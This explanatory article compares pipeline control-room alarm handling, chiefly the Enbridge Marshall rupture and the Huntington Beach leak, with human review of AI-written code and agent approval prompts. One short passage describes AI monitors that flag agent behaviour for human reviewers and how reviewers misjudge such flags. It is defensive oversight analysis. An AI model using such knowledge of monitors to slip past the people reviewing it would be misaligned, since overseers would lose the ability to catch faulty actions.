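# What pipeline control room failures teach about human verification of AI outputs

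## What does a pipeline controller check, and what does a reviewer of AI output check?

Human verification means that a person judges what an automated system reports or produces before anyone relies on it. Oil pipeline companies have done this for decades. A few people in a control room watch hundreds of miles of pipe on computer screens, and when an alarm sounds they decide whether oil is really escaping. Companies that use artificial intelligence (AI) now do this too. A person reads the code an AI system has written, or approves the next step of an AI agent, a system that uses tools to take a series of actions, such as editing files or running commands. Pipeline accidents have left a long public record of how such judgements go wrong. How much that record can teach us about checking AI depends on how similar the two jobs are.

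### Running a pipeline from a distance

Pump stations push liquid along a pipeline, valves close off sections of it, and meters record how much passes. *Enbridge Incorporated Hazardous Liquid Pipeline Rupture and Release* (2012), an accident report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes Line 6B, which the Canadian company Enbridge ran for 293 miles from Indiana across Michigan to Ontario. In 2010 it carried about 11.9 million gallons of crude oil a day, or some 8,300 gallons a minute. Its controllers worked in Edmonton, Alberta, and the one at the Line 6B desk also handled three other lines.

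The eCFR's *Transportation of Hazardous Liquids by Pipeline*, part of the US federal rules, defines a controller as a qualified individual who monitors and operates a pipeline remotely from a control room, with both authority over its operation and accountability for it. The controller works through SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition), the computer system that shows sensor readings and sends commands to pumps and valves. The screen typically shows pressures, flow rates and valve positions, according to the Federal Register's *Pipeline Safety Control Room Management/Human Factors* (2009), the notice that introduced the US control room rules. Transmitters along the line and at the pump stations also send in the liquid's temperature and gravity (a measure of density), according to *Control Centers*, a page by the pipeline operator Plains.

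None of this information is quite live. In many systems the control room computer collects readings from each field site in turn and then starts again, so two numbers on the same screen can come from different moments. Some systems transmit a reading only when it has changed by more than a set amount. An instrument can stick at one value, and a technician can enter a figure by hand while the real one is missing. The American Petroleum Institute's *Computational Pipeline Monitoring for Liquid Pipelines* (2002), an industry standard whose 2007 edition is now binding under US rules, covers these problems at length because they affect leak detection.

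### Oil in, oil out

A leak detection system is software that compares what enters a pipeline with what leaves it and raises an alarm when the two do not match. The simplest version just subtracts one meter total from the other. Better ones also allow for line pack, the amount of liquid that the pipe itself holds, which goes up with pressure because liquid compresses slightly:

imbalance = volume in − volume out − increase in line pack

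Suppose the meters on Line 6B show 41,000 gallons going in over five minutes and 38,000 coming out, a difference of 3,000 gallons. If the pressure readings imply that the pipe now holds 2,800 gallons more, the imbalance is only 200 gallons, and measurement error might explain it. If the pressures have not risen, the oil has probably left the pipe some other way. The software raises its alarm once the imbalance passes a threshold that somebody has to choose.

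Enbridge's version, the Material Balance System (MBS), ran a hydraulic model of the pipeline alongside SCADA. The model calculated the expected flow and pressure in each section, and the software compared those figures with the meter readings. It had separate alarms for 5-minute, 20-minute and 2-hour windows, because a large leak shows up in the shortest window, while the volume lost to a slow leak takes hours to stand out from the noise.

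All of this works best when the flow is steady. Starting a pump pushes oil into the near end of a line before the far end responds, so for a while more goes in than comes out, even without a leak. Stopping a pump also disturbs the readings. The American Petroleum Institute warns that these changes can set off alarms during normal operation, and that while they last, a leak has to be significantly larger for software to detect it. The MBS alarms also cleared when a line shut down, because the oil had stopped moving, so a cleared alarm did not mean the underlying problem was gone.

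The worst confusion comes from column separation, also called slack line. Where the pressure in a pipe falls below the point at which the liquid turns to vapour, a bubble forms and liquid no longer fills the pipe. This happens mostly on high ground, where the pressure is lowest, and raising the pressure fixes it. Until then, the model can't predict the meter readings correctly, because it assumes the pipe is full of liquid. Enbridge's analysts treated the MBS as unreliable whenever they saw column separation. But the NTSB points out that any void in the line, including one left by a large loss of oil, would produce signs of column separation in the software. An analyst who reported column separation could therefore be reading the screen correctly and still miss a rupture.

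### One alarm, from sensor to decision

In Enbridge's control room in July 2010, readings from the field went through SCADA into the MBS. Whenever the imbalance passed the threshold, the controller got a visual alert and the same sound that SCADA used for every other alarm, urgent or trivial. Under the control room's procedures, the controller then recorded the event as an abnormal operation and told the shift lead.

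Someone then had to identify the cause of the alarm. The American Petroleum Institute sorts the possible causes into missing or wrong data, an unusual operating condition such as column separation, and a possible release of liquid. Ideally the software would do this sorting, but many systems produce only one type of alarm and leave people to work out the cause. At Enbridge, the shift lead nearly always handed the alarm to an MBS analyst, a specialist in the software. An analyst who found vapour in the line was supposed to report that the software was showing column separation and was unreliable, and to add that starting the line was the controller's decision. The control room expected the analyst to call the alarm "valid" or "false", but the analysts did not use those words. One analyst later told investigators that it was the controller's job to work out from the pressures whether there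 was a leak. Each of the three people who handled the alarm had some reason to think that the judgement was someone else's to make.

Controllers checked an MBS alarm by looking for other signs of a leak. Enbridge kept a list of leak triggers: a sudden drop in pressure, a sudden change in flow, a pump station that shut itself down while pressure fell, and an active MBS alarm. One or two triggers called for closer watching, and three or more for an immediate shutdown. The triggers were not all independent, because the MBS used the same SCADA pressure and flow readings that the controller would consult to check it. Staff could also send someone to look at the pipe, which would provide evidence that didn't depend on those readings.

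Staff then had to decide whether to keep the line running or shut it down. Enbridge required a shutdown if they could not rule out a leak within 10 minutes. Such a rule is possible because a controller can return a pipeline to a safe state, with pumps off and valves closed. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2005), a letter to the US pipeline regulator, judged the cost of one needless shutdown small compared with the possible cost of a spill, though the total cost grows with the number of false alarms. Enbridge's paperwork, however, favored a "false" verdict, after which the line could restart without further approval. Restarting after a "valid" verdict required the consent of an on-call supervisor or regional management.

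US rules have since become more specific about what should worry an operator. The Louisiana Administrative Code, which repeats the federal text, lists an unanticipated or unexplained pressure loss outside normal operating pressures. By default, a loss of more than 10 percent within 15 minutes meets that pressure threshold. Because the rule says "unexplained," a controller who has an explanation for the loss, even a wrong one, may not think the rule applies.

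One reason to keep a person in this chain is that valves that slam shut automatically can cause damaging pressure surges. The American Petroleum Institute therefore wants careful study before anyone automates the response. *Safety and Human Factors Considerations in Control Rooms of Oil and Gas* (Meshkati, 2006) gives a more general reason. Designers cannot foresee every way a complex system will fail, so companies keep operators "to plug the holes in the designer's imagination", a phrase Meshkati takes from the safety researcher Jens Rasmussen.

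### Reviewing what an AI system has done

The most familiar AI review task is reading a finished output. For example, a developer asks an AI system to fix a fault in a program, and the system returns a change that deletes some lines and adds others, perhaps across a dozen files, usually with a written summary and some test results. The reviewer follows the same steps as a controller in the control room, but the first is much harder because no alarm helps the reviewer find the suspicious line. In the attribution step, the reviewer asks whether an odd-looking line is a mistake or a sound choice that they don't yet understand. To confirm a suspicion, the reviewer can run the program, write a new test or read the surrounding code. The reviewer then decides whether to accept the change into the product, repair it or send it back.

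Approving an agent's next action looks more like control room work. When the agent proposes to delete a folder or install software, for example, work pauses and an approval prompt appears so that a person can allow or refuse the action. The prompt interrupts the person as an alarm would, but it usually doesn't indicate that anything is wrong. It appears because that type of action needs permission, and it would look the same whether the action was sensible or disastrous. The person has to judge which it is from the text of the command and what they remember of the task. If nobody answers the prompt, the action normally isn't taken, whereas a pipeline keeps pumping when nobody answers an alarm.

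*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight of AI systems, describes monitoring as a signal detection task, in which people search for cues that something is wrong. It separates monitoring from intervention, which means stopping, overriding or modifying what the system does. According to the framework, monitoring suffers when the cues are hidden, delayed or scattered across several systems. A pipeline controller faces all three problems, and so does a reviewer who sees one command from an agent's long sequence, or the changed lines of a program without the code that depends on them. But the controller has one advantage. Oil that enters the pipe must either come out or stay in it, so a large enough discrepancy has to be explained. Software has no equivalent check. Tests come closest, but they cover only what somebody thought to test, and sometimes the AI system that wrote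 the code also wrote the tests.

### Four outcomes and two kinds of judgement

The terms of signal detection apply to both settings. A fault is either present or absent, and the person either objects or lets things proceed.

| Outcome | Fault present? | Controller with a leak alarm | Reviewer with an AI's work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit | Yes | Declares a leak and shuts down | Rejects or repairs a faulty change; refuses a harmful action |
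| Miss | Yes | Explains the alarm away and keeps pumping | Approves the faulty change or harmful action |
| False alarm | No | Shuts down a sound pipeline | Rejects sound work |
| Correct dismissal | No | Finds a harmless cause and carries on | Approves sound work |

The hit rate is the share of real faults that the person objects to, and the false alarm rate is the share of sound cases that the person objects to. Neither rate means much without the other. If one leak alarm in a hundred is real, a controller who dismisses them all is right 99 times in 100 but has a hit rate of zero.

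Software that raises alarms has the same four outcomes, and the person who reads an alarm can have a different outcome from the software. When Line 6B ruptured near Marshall, Michigan, in 2010, the leak detection alarm was a hit and the control room's reading of it was a miss. The industry uses these terms more loosely than the table does. The American Petroleum Institute calls "false alarm" a commonly misused term and insists that every leak detection alarm has a cause. Column separation, for example, can set off an alarm because it causes a real mismatch in volumes. That alarm is still false as a warning of a leak, and the controller has to decide whether there is a leak.

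Some outcomes are also more serious than others. *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025) gives the example of a train that brakes for an object it has mistaken for a person. That train may only run late, while failing to detect a real person is far more serious. The same paper cites a fault detection experiment by Müller and colleagues in which an AI system sometimes missed a fault and highlighted a healthy area at the same time. The combined effect was worse than the separate effects of the two errors added together. A code reviewer can make a similar pair of errors by objecting to a harmless line and missing the faulty one.

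A pipeline controller usually judges a warning and typically errs by rejecting a true one, whereas a reviewer of AI output usually judges a piece of work and typically errs by accepting a faulty one. The NTSB's *Supervisory Control and Data Acquisition (SCADA) in Liquid Pipelines* (2005) followed a series of accidents in which leaks went undetected after SCADA had shown signs of them. In a similar case in 2021, controllers received alarms for a real leak off Huntington Beach, California, and the operator's response, according to the NTSB's *Pipeline Safety Management Systems*, included 14 hours of troubleshooting. Investigators arrive after spills, so their records contain many missed leaks but little evidence of how often controllers judge correctly. The reviewer's error reflects what researchers call automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated output without enough checking.

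Both errors belong in the same row of the table because in each, something is wrong and a person lets it proceed. But the controller does this by rejecting the automated system's output, while the reviewer does it by accepting that output. Advice to trust the automated system more would have helped at Marshall, but it would make a careless code reviewer worse.

The two jobs overlap. Every leak detection system misses leaks below a certain size, and a controller who takes the absence of an alarm as proof that the pipe is intact is accepting an output much as a code reviewer does. Enbridge's controllers had a partial safeguard against this, a manual count of the volumes in the line every two hours. Some AI review also consists of judging warnings. A monitor is software, often another AI model, that watches an agent and flags suspect behaviour for people to review. Whoever works through those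 flags is in the controller's position, because many may turn out to be harmless and the dangerous error is to explain away the real one. The same person might review both the flags and the agent's code, and would need to guard against the opposite mistakes of dismissing a real warning and accepting faulty code.

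## How did a control room miss a ruptured pipeline for 17 hours?

Enbridge's Line 6B ruptured near Marshall, Michigan, at 5:58 p.m. on Sunday, 25 July 2010. The company's control room in Edmonton found out at 11:17 the next morning, when an employee of a local gas company called to report oil running into a creek. In that time, three shifts ran the line, the leak detection system raised repeated alarms, and staff started the pumps twice.

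Most of this account comes from the NTSB's accident report. The NTSB's *Control Room and Supervisory Control and Data Acquisition (SCADA)* (2012), a factual report from the same investigation, adds the phone calls, often minute by minute. Both reports call controllers "operators" and label staff by shift, so operator A1 was the controller at the Line 6B desk on shift A. All times are Eastern.

### An alarm that cleared by itself

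Enbridge had planned to stop the line for ten hours that evening to suit its delivery schedule. Operator A1 had 29 years of experience but had just come back from six months of disability leave, and was requalifying under a mentor, operator A2, who sat beside him working on other projects. At 5:55 p.m. A1 began switching off pumps in order down the line, and at 5:57 he raised the pressure at a control valve downstream of the Marshall pump station. About 45 seconds later the pipe split open 0.6 miles past the station.

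Operator A1 received three alarms for Marshall almost together, for an invalid pressure reading, low pressure on the inlet side of the pumps, and the station shutting itself down. Within the same few seconds, he sent Marshall its stop command, the next step in his planned shutdown, so the station stopped just when he expected it to. By 6:03 he had received six more invalid-pressure alarms, another for low inlet pressure, and the 5-minute MBS alarm, the one for the largest leaks.

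At 6:05 MBS analyst A said that column separation near Marshall had caused the alarm. Operator A1 agreed, and said the vapour would probably stay there until the 4 a.m. startup. A minute later the MBS alarm cleared, as these alarms do once the oil stops moving. Both operators told investigators that they then stopped worrying about the low pressure at Marshall, which stayed at zero all night.

The control room now had three of the leak triggers on Enbridge's own list: the sudden pressure drop, the station that had shut itself down, and the MBS alarm. Together they required an immediate shutdown and emergency calls to field staff. The shutdown was already happening for other reasons. The NTSB does not dwell on this, but it probably made the wrong explanation easier to accept, because staff could believe in column separation without having to decide whether to keep the oil moving. The emergency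 calls were the remaining step that could have exposed the rupture, but nobody made them. Stopping the line did not make it safe either, because the closed valves isolated a 75-mile stretch with the break inside it, and oil kept draining out.

### The handover

Shift B took over between 8:00 and 8:30 p.m. Enbridge listed what outgoing staff should tell their replacements but did not require a written record. Operator B1 said he heard about the coming startup but not about the alarms. Operator A1 said he had mentioned the alarms, according to the NTSB's factual report. Without a written handover, investigators had only the two operators' memories. Shift lead B1, one of the two people supervising the room, said he knew nothing of the shutdown, the alarm or the planned startup.

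Operator B1 learned that an inspection tool was inside the line and that Enbridge had closed off the Niles pump station, two stations upstream of Marshall, to accommodate it. Without the Niles pumps he expected low pressure and a difficult startup, so he already had an explanation when the low pressure came.

### Two startups

Operator B1 started the line at 4:04 a.m. on Monday. The first 5-minute MBS alarm appeared at 4:12, and MBS analyst B told him that column separation had caused it. The analyst then realized that nobody had set up the software for the closed valves at Niles, so it was using pressure readings that no longer reflected the line. He finished correcting this at about the time the startup ended. The NTSB thinks this real fault made the alarms less credible. It also gave the staff another harmless explanation for strange readings.

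By 4:24 the pressure just downstream of Marshall was still below 1 pound per square inch (psi). Enbridge's ten-minute limit had run out, but shift lead B2 and the analyst told operator B1 to keep pumping, and the staff turned to an unapproved draft procedure that allowed more time. Operator B1 started a larger pump. During this startup he told the operator of the Sarnia terminal, at the far end of the line, that the pipe must have drained "or else I'm leaking. One of the two." The pressure at Marshall never rose above 3 psi, and he shut the line down at 5:03.

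The second startup began at 7:20. More MBS alarms followed from 7:36, and the pressure never rose above 4 psi. Operator B1 stopped the line at 7:52, just before he went home. The NTSB calculated that the two startups together pumped 683,436 gallons into the broken line, 81 percent of the 843,444 gallons released.

### The missing oil

The staff had the figures for a volume check before they decided on the second startup. At about 5:00 a.m., operator B1 reported that oil was entering the line at about 396,000 gallons an hour, and the Sarnia operator confirmed that only 71,062 gallons had arrived since the startup. The pumps had run for 59 minutes, so at that rate about 389,000 gallons had gone in and about 318,000 gallons, or 82 percent, had not arrived. Enbridge's procedure for volume differences required staff to do a ten-minute comparison of oil in and oil out, and to treat a gap of more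 than 10 percent as a confirmed leak.

A large gap does have an innocent explanation after a long shutdown. If oil has drained out of the pipe into terminals, the pumps must refill the pipe before much comes out at the far end. The staff used the company's line balance reports to estimate that 632 cubic metres had drained away. In a phone call at about 6:35, a shift lead gave the total pumped in as 1,600 cubic metres, somewhat more than the flow rate implies. In gallons, their own figures come to this:

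| Volume | Gallons (approximate) |
|---|---|
| Pumped in | 423,000 |
| Received at the far end | −71,000 |
| Needed to refill the drained pipe | −167,000 |
| **Unexplained** | **185,000** |

Even after the full allowance for refilling, 44 percent of the oil was unaccounted for. The shift lead noticed and asked MBS analyst B why 1,600 cubic metres had not filled the gap. The analyst answered that the oil had gone into line pack, because the pumps were pushing it through 137 miles of pipe at low pressure. But line pack grows only as the pressure rises, and the pressure at Marshall was close to zero. Under Enbridge's procedure, an imbalance of any size without a matching rise in pressure was also enough to declare a leak.

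The staff's estimate of 632 cubic metres of drained oil is also questionable. A balance report can show that oil is missing, but not whether it drained into a terminal or ran into a wetland. If the startups accounted for 683,436 gallons of the release, about 160,000 gallons escaped at other times, which is close to the staff's estimate of 632 cubic metres, or 167,000 gallons. The NTSB does not make this comparison, and the match may be a coincidence. But shift B quite possibly measured part of the oil that had leaked and then took that measurement as a reason not to suspect a leak.

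Acting on the volume check at 5 a.m. would have prevented the second startup. If the shift lead's figure for the first startup is right, the second pumped roughly 260,000 gallons into the pipeline, equal to about 31 percent of the spill.

### The analyst's diagnosis

The decision to restart came out of that 6:35 call between the shift lead, the on-call supervisor and, on speakerphone, MBS analyst B. All three knew a leak was possible. The supervisor objected that column separation did not usually involve so much oil, and said they could either consider it a leak or try again. The shift lead said the missing oil was either packed into the line somewhere or on the ground, and suggested consulting regional management first.

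They looked up the procedure, which depended on whether the alarm was valid. The supervisor asked the analyst what he would call it, and he replied, "just call it a false alarm". That label allowed them to restart without asking the region, and the supervisor told them to try again. Under the procedure, they had to decide whether the software was reliable rather than where 185,000 gallons of oil had gone. The analyst could have been right about the software without knowing anything about the oil.

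Besides judging the alarm, he supplied a cause, column separation, and a remedy, restarting with more pressure upstream of Marshall. The NTSB judged that this made him the team's leader in practice, although he had no such position. The remedy was especially harmful because it made the diagnosis impossible to disprove. If the problem was too little pumping power, a failed startup meant only that the line needed more. The staff reasoned this way after the second failure, when the shift lead told the supervisor that they lacked the power to close up the column and said he would call field staff to get more pumps running.

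People had understandable reasons to defer to Analyst B, who had spent 20 years as a controller before taking up his post. Operator B1 had three and a half years at the job and assumed that the shift leads knew at least as much as he did. Shift lead B2 described himself to investigators as "first and foremost" a leader of people. The supervisor had long experience, but the NTSB concluded from the transcript that he lacked the technical knowledge to question the analyst properly. The NTSB compared the case to a 1990 runway collision in Detroit, in which a captain newly back from a long absence relied on his first officer to navigate on the ground, and the first officer led them onto an active runway.

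By Monday morning two analysts, a supervisor and several others had accepted column separation as the explanation, but much of this agreement was one opinion passed along. Although the two analysts reached their conclusions about ten hours apart, they used the same software, which shows column separation when a pipeline loses a large amount of oil. The analysts' agreement was therefore poor evidence against a leak.

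The dissent had little effect because nobody was obliged to resolve it. The Sarnia operator could see the line on his own screen and told investigators that he had raised the possibility of a leak with both shift leads and the analyst. The analyst dismissed it, and the Sarnia operator, busy with other problems, did not pursue it. Operator B1 had the authority to keep the line shut if he thought it unsafe, but he ran the second startup as instructed. Before going off duty, he and the Sarnia operator talked again, and one of them said it looked like a leak and something felt wrong. The two NTSB documents differ on which of them said this.

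### Three records that could have settled it

The control room had information that could distinguish a rupture from column separation, but nobody on the first two shifts used it properly.

Neither the elevation profile nor the alarm history supported the analyst's theory of column separation at Marshall. Column separation usually forms on high ground, but the pipe climbs only about 30 feet overall between Marshall and the next pump station. In the year before the accident, Line 6B had three MBS alarms that staff put down to column separation, all from beyond the Stockbridge station, which is more than 40 miles downstream of Marshall. Yet the shift lead told the supervisor that they had column separation at Marshall quite often.

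The pressure history was the most useful of the three. Shift lead B2 told investigators that the staff had reviewed it, but only back to the 4 a.m. startup. By then the pressure at Marshall had been zero for ten hours. The staff could see only that the pressure failed to rise, which is about what one would expect from either a drained pipe or a broken one. Readings from Sunday afternoon would have shown them the pressure falling to zero during the shutdown, on a line that had been holding enough pressure to keep its oil liquid.

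Enbridge had written this test into a procedure. If pressure did not spread along the line soon after a startup, the operator was to check whether there had been enough holding pressure during the shutdown. If so, he was to treat the problem as a confirmed leak, and if not, he was to suspect column separation.

Operator B1, busy with his other three lines, told investigators he had not looked at the history himself and had expected the shift leads and the analyst to do it. Under their flowchart, the analysts were supposed to examine all the flow and pressure trends before reporting column separation.

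Enbridge specialists later reproduced the rupture on a simulator and concluded that the control room had enough information to identify it. That conclusion may reflect hindsight. According to the NTSB's factual report, the location of the simulated leak was chosen beforehand, and the signs of a leak are obvious to someone who knows where it is. The events of shift C are better evidence that a controller could have found those signs.

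### What operator C1 did differently

Operator C1, who had six years' experience, took over the Line 6B desk at about 8:00 on Monday morning. He told investigators that his briefing did not make sense. Too much oil had supposedly drained away, and he had started Line 6B without the Niles station before, so its closure did not seem to explain the trouble. He went back through the SCADA data to Sunday's shutdown and found the large pressure drop at Marshall, which he regarded as a leak trigger and showed to shift lead C1.

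Operator C1 wanted to know how the line had stopped, while nearly everyone else was trying to get it started. That took him to the one part of the record in which the two explanations looked different. Being new to the problem alone does not explain why he looked there, since operator B1 had also been new to it when his shift began, and so were the shift leads on shift C, one of whom began the morning by asking for more pumping power.

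His discovery led to two calls. At 9:49, shift lead C2 called an electrician at the Marshall station and asked whether he had seen anything. The electrician had checked the whole station and found no leak. The control room needed an independent check like this one, but nobody had inspected the pipe outside the station, and the oil was coming out more than half a mile away. The NTSB's final report goes too far when it says there was no evidence that the control room sought information from anyone near Marshall, because its own factual report records this call.

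At 10:16 the same shift lead called Enbridge's regional manager in Chicago. He described the column separation, the failed startups and the pressures that had dropped to zero during the shutdown, and wondered whether someone should check the pipe on either side of Marshall. The manager didn't think so. He suspected a fault in the computer or the instruments, even though the shift lead had pointed out that all three pressure transmitters had gone to zero together. The manager also said, "We haven't had any phone calls", and gave permission to start the line a third time.

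The manager asked whether the control room wanted an inspection and told the shift lead to call back if they definitely decided to have someone walk the line. Enbridge's procedures already made the shift lead responsible for emergency calls to the field when he had enough leak triggers. But he raised his suspicion as a question to the manager, who had less of the data, and took the answer as a no, though the manager had not quite forbidden an inspection. The line was already shut down, so sending someone to look would have cost the company very little.

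### Why silence was weak evidence

The manager reasoned that if the pipeline had ruptured in good weather, people would smell it and Enbridge would hear about it. At 9:25 on Sunday evening, a resident had told the local 911 dispatcher about a very strong smell of natural gas or perhaps crude oil, and seven more calls came in over the next 14 hours. Firefighters searched the area with a gas detector that was unlikely to register crude oil except at close range, found nothing, and left before 11 p.m. Dispatchers told later callers that the fire department had already investigated, and did not tell Enbridge about the calls.

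The lack of calls was evidence against a leak only to the extent that a leak would have led someone to call the company. If half of all ruptures in an area like this went unreported to the pipeline's owner for 16 hours, the absence of calls would only halve the odds of a rupture, while the missing oil, zero pressure and repeated alarms should have raised those odds many times over. Enbridge also had some reason to doubt that the public would call. In a 2009 survey for its public awareness programme, only 23 percent of the affected public and 47 percent of emergency officials described themselves as very well informed about local pipelines. The brochures Enbridge mailed out did not include the pipeline's location.

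The NTSB concluded that the control room had misread the lack of outside calls as evidence that the line was intact. It distinguished this from the mistake of the firefighters, who went out to check but looked only for natural gas and discounted the smell when they found none.

An employee of Consumers Energy, a gas and electric utility that had received about 20 reports of gas leaks, finally called the Edmonton control room at 11:17. The control room closed the valves on both sides of the break within about a minute.

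### The findings on teamwork and training

The NTSB attributed the misreading of the rupture, and the two startups that followed, to the control room team's ineffective performance. It found that Enbridge had not trained its staff to work as a team or given them enough practice in recognizing leaks, and that the staff had put more weight on the analyst's flawed interpretation than on reliable signs such as zero pressure. In its statement of probable cause, the NTSB listed inadequate control room training among the organizational failures that made the prolonged release possible.

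Controllers trained for about six months, practised emergencies on a simulator every year and had to requalify every three years. But the simulators had no MBS alarms, so controllers learned to recognize leaks from pressure changes alone. They did not train with the analysts and had no realistic practice at responding when an expert told them a leak alarm was false. Analysts, shift leads and supervisors did not have to requalify, though they had a large say in whether a line ran. Few of the people involved had ever seen a real rupture, but all of them were familiar with harmless MBS alarms. The number of controllers had also grown quickly, from 89 at the start of 2007 to 117 in July 2010, and some told investigators that overall experience had fallen.

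Canada's pipeline regulator at the time, the National Energy Board (2013), inspected the control room two years after the accident and came to similar conclusions. It found that roles and lines of authority had been unclear, and that the standard training had not covered ruptures during a shutdown, the situation operator A1 faced.

Investigators had recorded calls, computer logs and interviews, so the evidence for what happened that night is very good. The evidence that team training would have prevented it is weaker, because the NTSB relied on general research on teams and on experience in aviation and shipping, with no comparison between trained and untrained pipeline teams. Inexperience can't explain everything either, since Operators A1 and A2 had 59 years of experience between them and still accepted column separation within minutes.

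A narrower explanation fits the facts at least as well. Enbridge's procedures let staff stop looking for a leak once they had diagnosed column separation, even though a large leak produces the same indications. By 2012, according to the National Energy Board, the company instead treated any confirmed column separation as a leak trigger in its own right. The same diagnosis from an analyst would then move the control room closer to stopping the line. Enbridge also restricted analysts to saying whether an alarm was valid, and gave each shift senior technical advisors to help assess abnormal conditions.

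It introduced a handover form that both operators had to sign. The National Energy Board examined a random sample of these forms and found both signatures on every one. But some operators had not ticked off the documents they were supposed to review, and their supervisor did not seem to have noticed.

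## How often do controllers catch leaks, and what separates catches from misses?

Marshall was one night in one control room, and we can't tell whether it was typical because nobody has published how many leaks controllers face and how many they catch. US agencies have collected data close to this, on who noticed a leak first and how long the pipeline then took to stop.

### Who notices first

In 2005 the NTSB reviewed the 13 hazardous liquid accidents it had investigated between April 1992 and October 2004. In ten of them, some aspect of the SCADA system had contributed to the severity of the accident. The main problem was the delay between when a controller recognized a leak and when they began to respond. The failure at Marshall was slightly different, because most of the staff there never accepted that there was a leak.

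A second count, in the NTSB's letter to the pipeline regulator, covers 28 pipeline systems that had leaks of more than 50,000 gallons. Sixteen had leak detection software, which was the first to detect six of those 16 leaks. Outsiders found two of the 16, compared with five of the 12 leaks on systems without software. The software probably helped, but with so few leaks, a gap at least that wide would occur by chance about one time in eleven even if the software made no difference.

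*Leak Detection Study* (Shaw, Phillips and colleagues, 2012), written for the regulator, the Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration (PHMSA), covered more leaks. It used the incident reports that companies had filed with PHMSA between January 2010 and July 2012. In 197 of them, hazardous liquids were released along a pipeline's route rather than inside a company's own site.

| First to identify the release | Releases |
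|---|---|
| Member of the public | 45 |
| Local company staff | 38 |
| Leak detection software or SCADA | 23 |
| Emergency responder | 14 |
| Pipeline controller | 10 |
| Air patrol | 10 |
| Ground patrol | 4 |
| Pressure test or other | 10 |
| Nobody named | 43 |

Shaw and colleagues put the control room's share at about 17 percent, which matches the 33 of 197 releases credited to controllers or their systems. If we leave out the 43 releases for which the table lists no one, the share rises to 21 percent, compared with 38 percent for the public and emergency responders together. On gas transmission lines, the control room's share was around 16 percent.

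The study also did a separate count of releases from pipelines where the relevant system was working at the time. Leak detection software identified 17 of 86 such releases, and SCADA identified 43 of 152. The SCADA figure is inconsistent with the table, which attributes only 33 releases to controllers and all their systems combined. It may include cases where SCADA data helped someone who already suspected a leak. The companies supplied the data and nobody audited it, so all of these percentages are rough.

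One in five is not a hit rate for controllers, because many leaks are too small for the software to detect. The software's error grows with the flow. On a pipeline as busy as Line 6B, a leak of 1 percent of the flow would release about 119,000 gallons a day, and meters can easily be off by a fraction of that. Of the 132 releases from the pipe wall or its seams, 104 were below the average volume of 29,230 gallons. When the software raises no alarm, the miss can't be blamed on a controller dismissing one. The count of catches also excludes leaks that a controller was about to act on when someone else, such as a farmer, called to report them.

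### From alarm to shutdown

When the software does detect a leak, it can do so within minutes. The NTSB lists four accidents where this happened: Winchester, Kentucky, in 2000 (one minute); Cohasset, Minnesota, in 2002 (three minutes); Gramercy, Louisiana, in 1996 (three minutes); and Bellingham, Washington, in 1999 (13 minutes). The Cohasset pipeline belonged to Enbridge, as did the one that ruptured at Marshall eight years later.

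Yet at Winchester, the controllers shut the line down two hours after the first leak alarm. At Bellingham, 74 minutes passed between the rupture and the command to close the valves, according to *Ensuring Timely Pipeline Shutdowns in Emergencies* (2024), a report by the National Academies, a US scientific advisory body. The pipe released about 237,000 gallons of gasoline into a creek. The gasoline caught fire about an hour and a half after the rupture and killed two children and an adult. The National Academies attribute the delay to several problems with the SCADA system, so the controllers may not have ignored a good warning. In both accidents, though, detection took only a small part of the time that the oil or gasoline was escaping.

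Most shutdowns are much quicker than these. Shaw and colleagues found that in 68 hazardous liquid releases, 32 pipelines were shut down within 14 minutes and another 27 within 40 minutes. Eight took from 1 to 44.5 hours.

The National Academies give newer figures, from 30 releases reported up to 2022 that could affect populated areas, drinking water or other sensitive places. The response times run from when somebody first identified the release to when the valve upstream of it closed, so they leave out the time before anyone recognized the leak. Where the control room could close that valve remotely, the average was 30 minutes and the longest time was 125. Where someone had to travel to the valve and turn it, the average was 171 minutes. Measured this way from the gas company's phone call, the Marshall response would have looked like one of the fastest in the country.

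### Eight alarms off Huntington Beach

The San Pedro Bay Pipeline ran 17 miles along the seabed from Platform Elly, off southern California, to a pump station in Long Beach. In January 2021 two container ships dragged their anchors into it during a storm. Nobody told the operator, Beta Offshore. Cracks grew in the damaged steel for months, and on 1 October the pipe leaked. The NTSB's *Anchor Strike of Underwater Pipeline and Eventual Crude Oil Release* (2024) describes in detail what the platform's control room did next.

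A tank that separates water from oil had malfunctioned, and the mixture entering the pipeline was about half water, compared with 0.5 percent on a normal day. The controllers were also getting alarms for lost communication with the shore, including six in one two-hour period. They fixed the tank at about 4:00 p.m., ten minutes before the leak detection system raised its first alarm.

The day and night controllers were both there and agreed that the water had probably caused it. They left a pump running for an hour while they watched a set of indicators that rise as a real leak becomes more likely. The indicators rose. The controllers then stopped the pump, let the line settle for half an hour and started again, and they repeated this cycle through the night.

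| Leak alarm | Pump last started | What the staff did after the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 4:10 p.m. | Already running | Watched the indicators; stopped the pump after an hour |
| 5:52 p.m. | 5:40 p.m. | Stopped the pump; looked for oil around the platform |
| 7:15 p.m. | 7:03 p.m. | Stopped the pump; rebooted the leak detection system |
| 8:39 p.m. | 8:29 p.m. | Stopped the pump; switched to the other flow meter |
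| 9:23 p.m. | 9:12 p.m. | Stopped the pump; found nothing wrong with the meters or valves |
| 10:01 p.m. | About 9:44 p.m. | Stopped the pump for 42 minutes |
| 11:30 p.m. | 11:15 p.m. | Measured the flow by hand; sent a boat out in the dark |
| 5:28 a.m. | 5:11 a.m. | Stopped the pump; sent the boat out again in daylight |

After every restart, the alarm came back within 10 to 17 minutes. A single alarm would be weak evidence of a leak, because starting a pump can trigger one even on a sound pipeline. But the staff had rebooted the software and changed the meter, and each time a fix failed, a harmless fault should have seemed less likely. Instead, they seem to have treated each failure as a reason to try another fix. According to the times in the table and the NTSB's account of the stops, a pump ran for about seven of the 14 hours between the first alarm and the final shutdown.

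The software also put the leak at "Mile 0", meaning the platform itself, when it was actually miles away on the seabed. A field operator therefore inspected the pumps, the meters and the pipe down to where it entered the water. He found no oil, and the controllers took this as further evidence that the alarms were false.

The location deserved much less trust than the alarm. The system calculated it from two pressure meters, one at each end of the pipeline. According to Beta's own spill plan, the error for leaks above 20 percent of the flow was about 5 percent of the distance between the meters, which would be nearly a mile here, and the error for smaller leaks would be greater. The absence of visible oil below the platform was good evidence that either the location was wrong or there was no leak, but the controllers considered only the second possibility.

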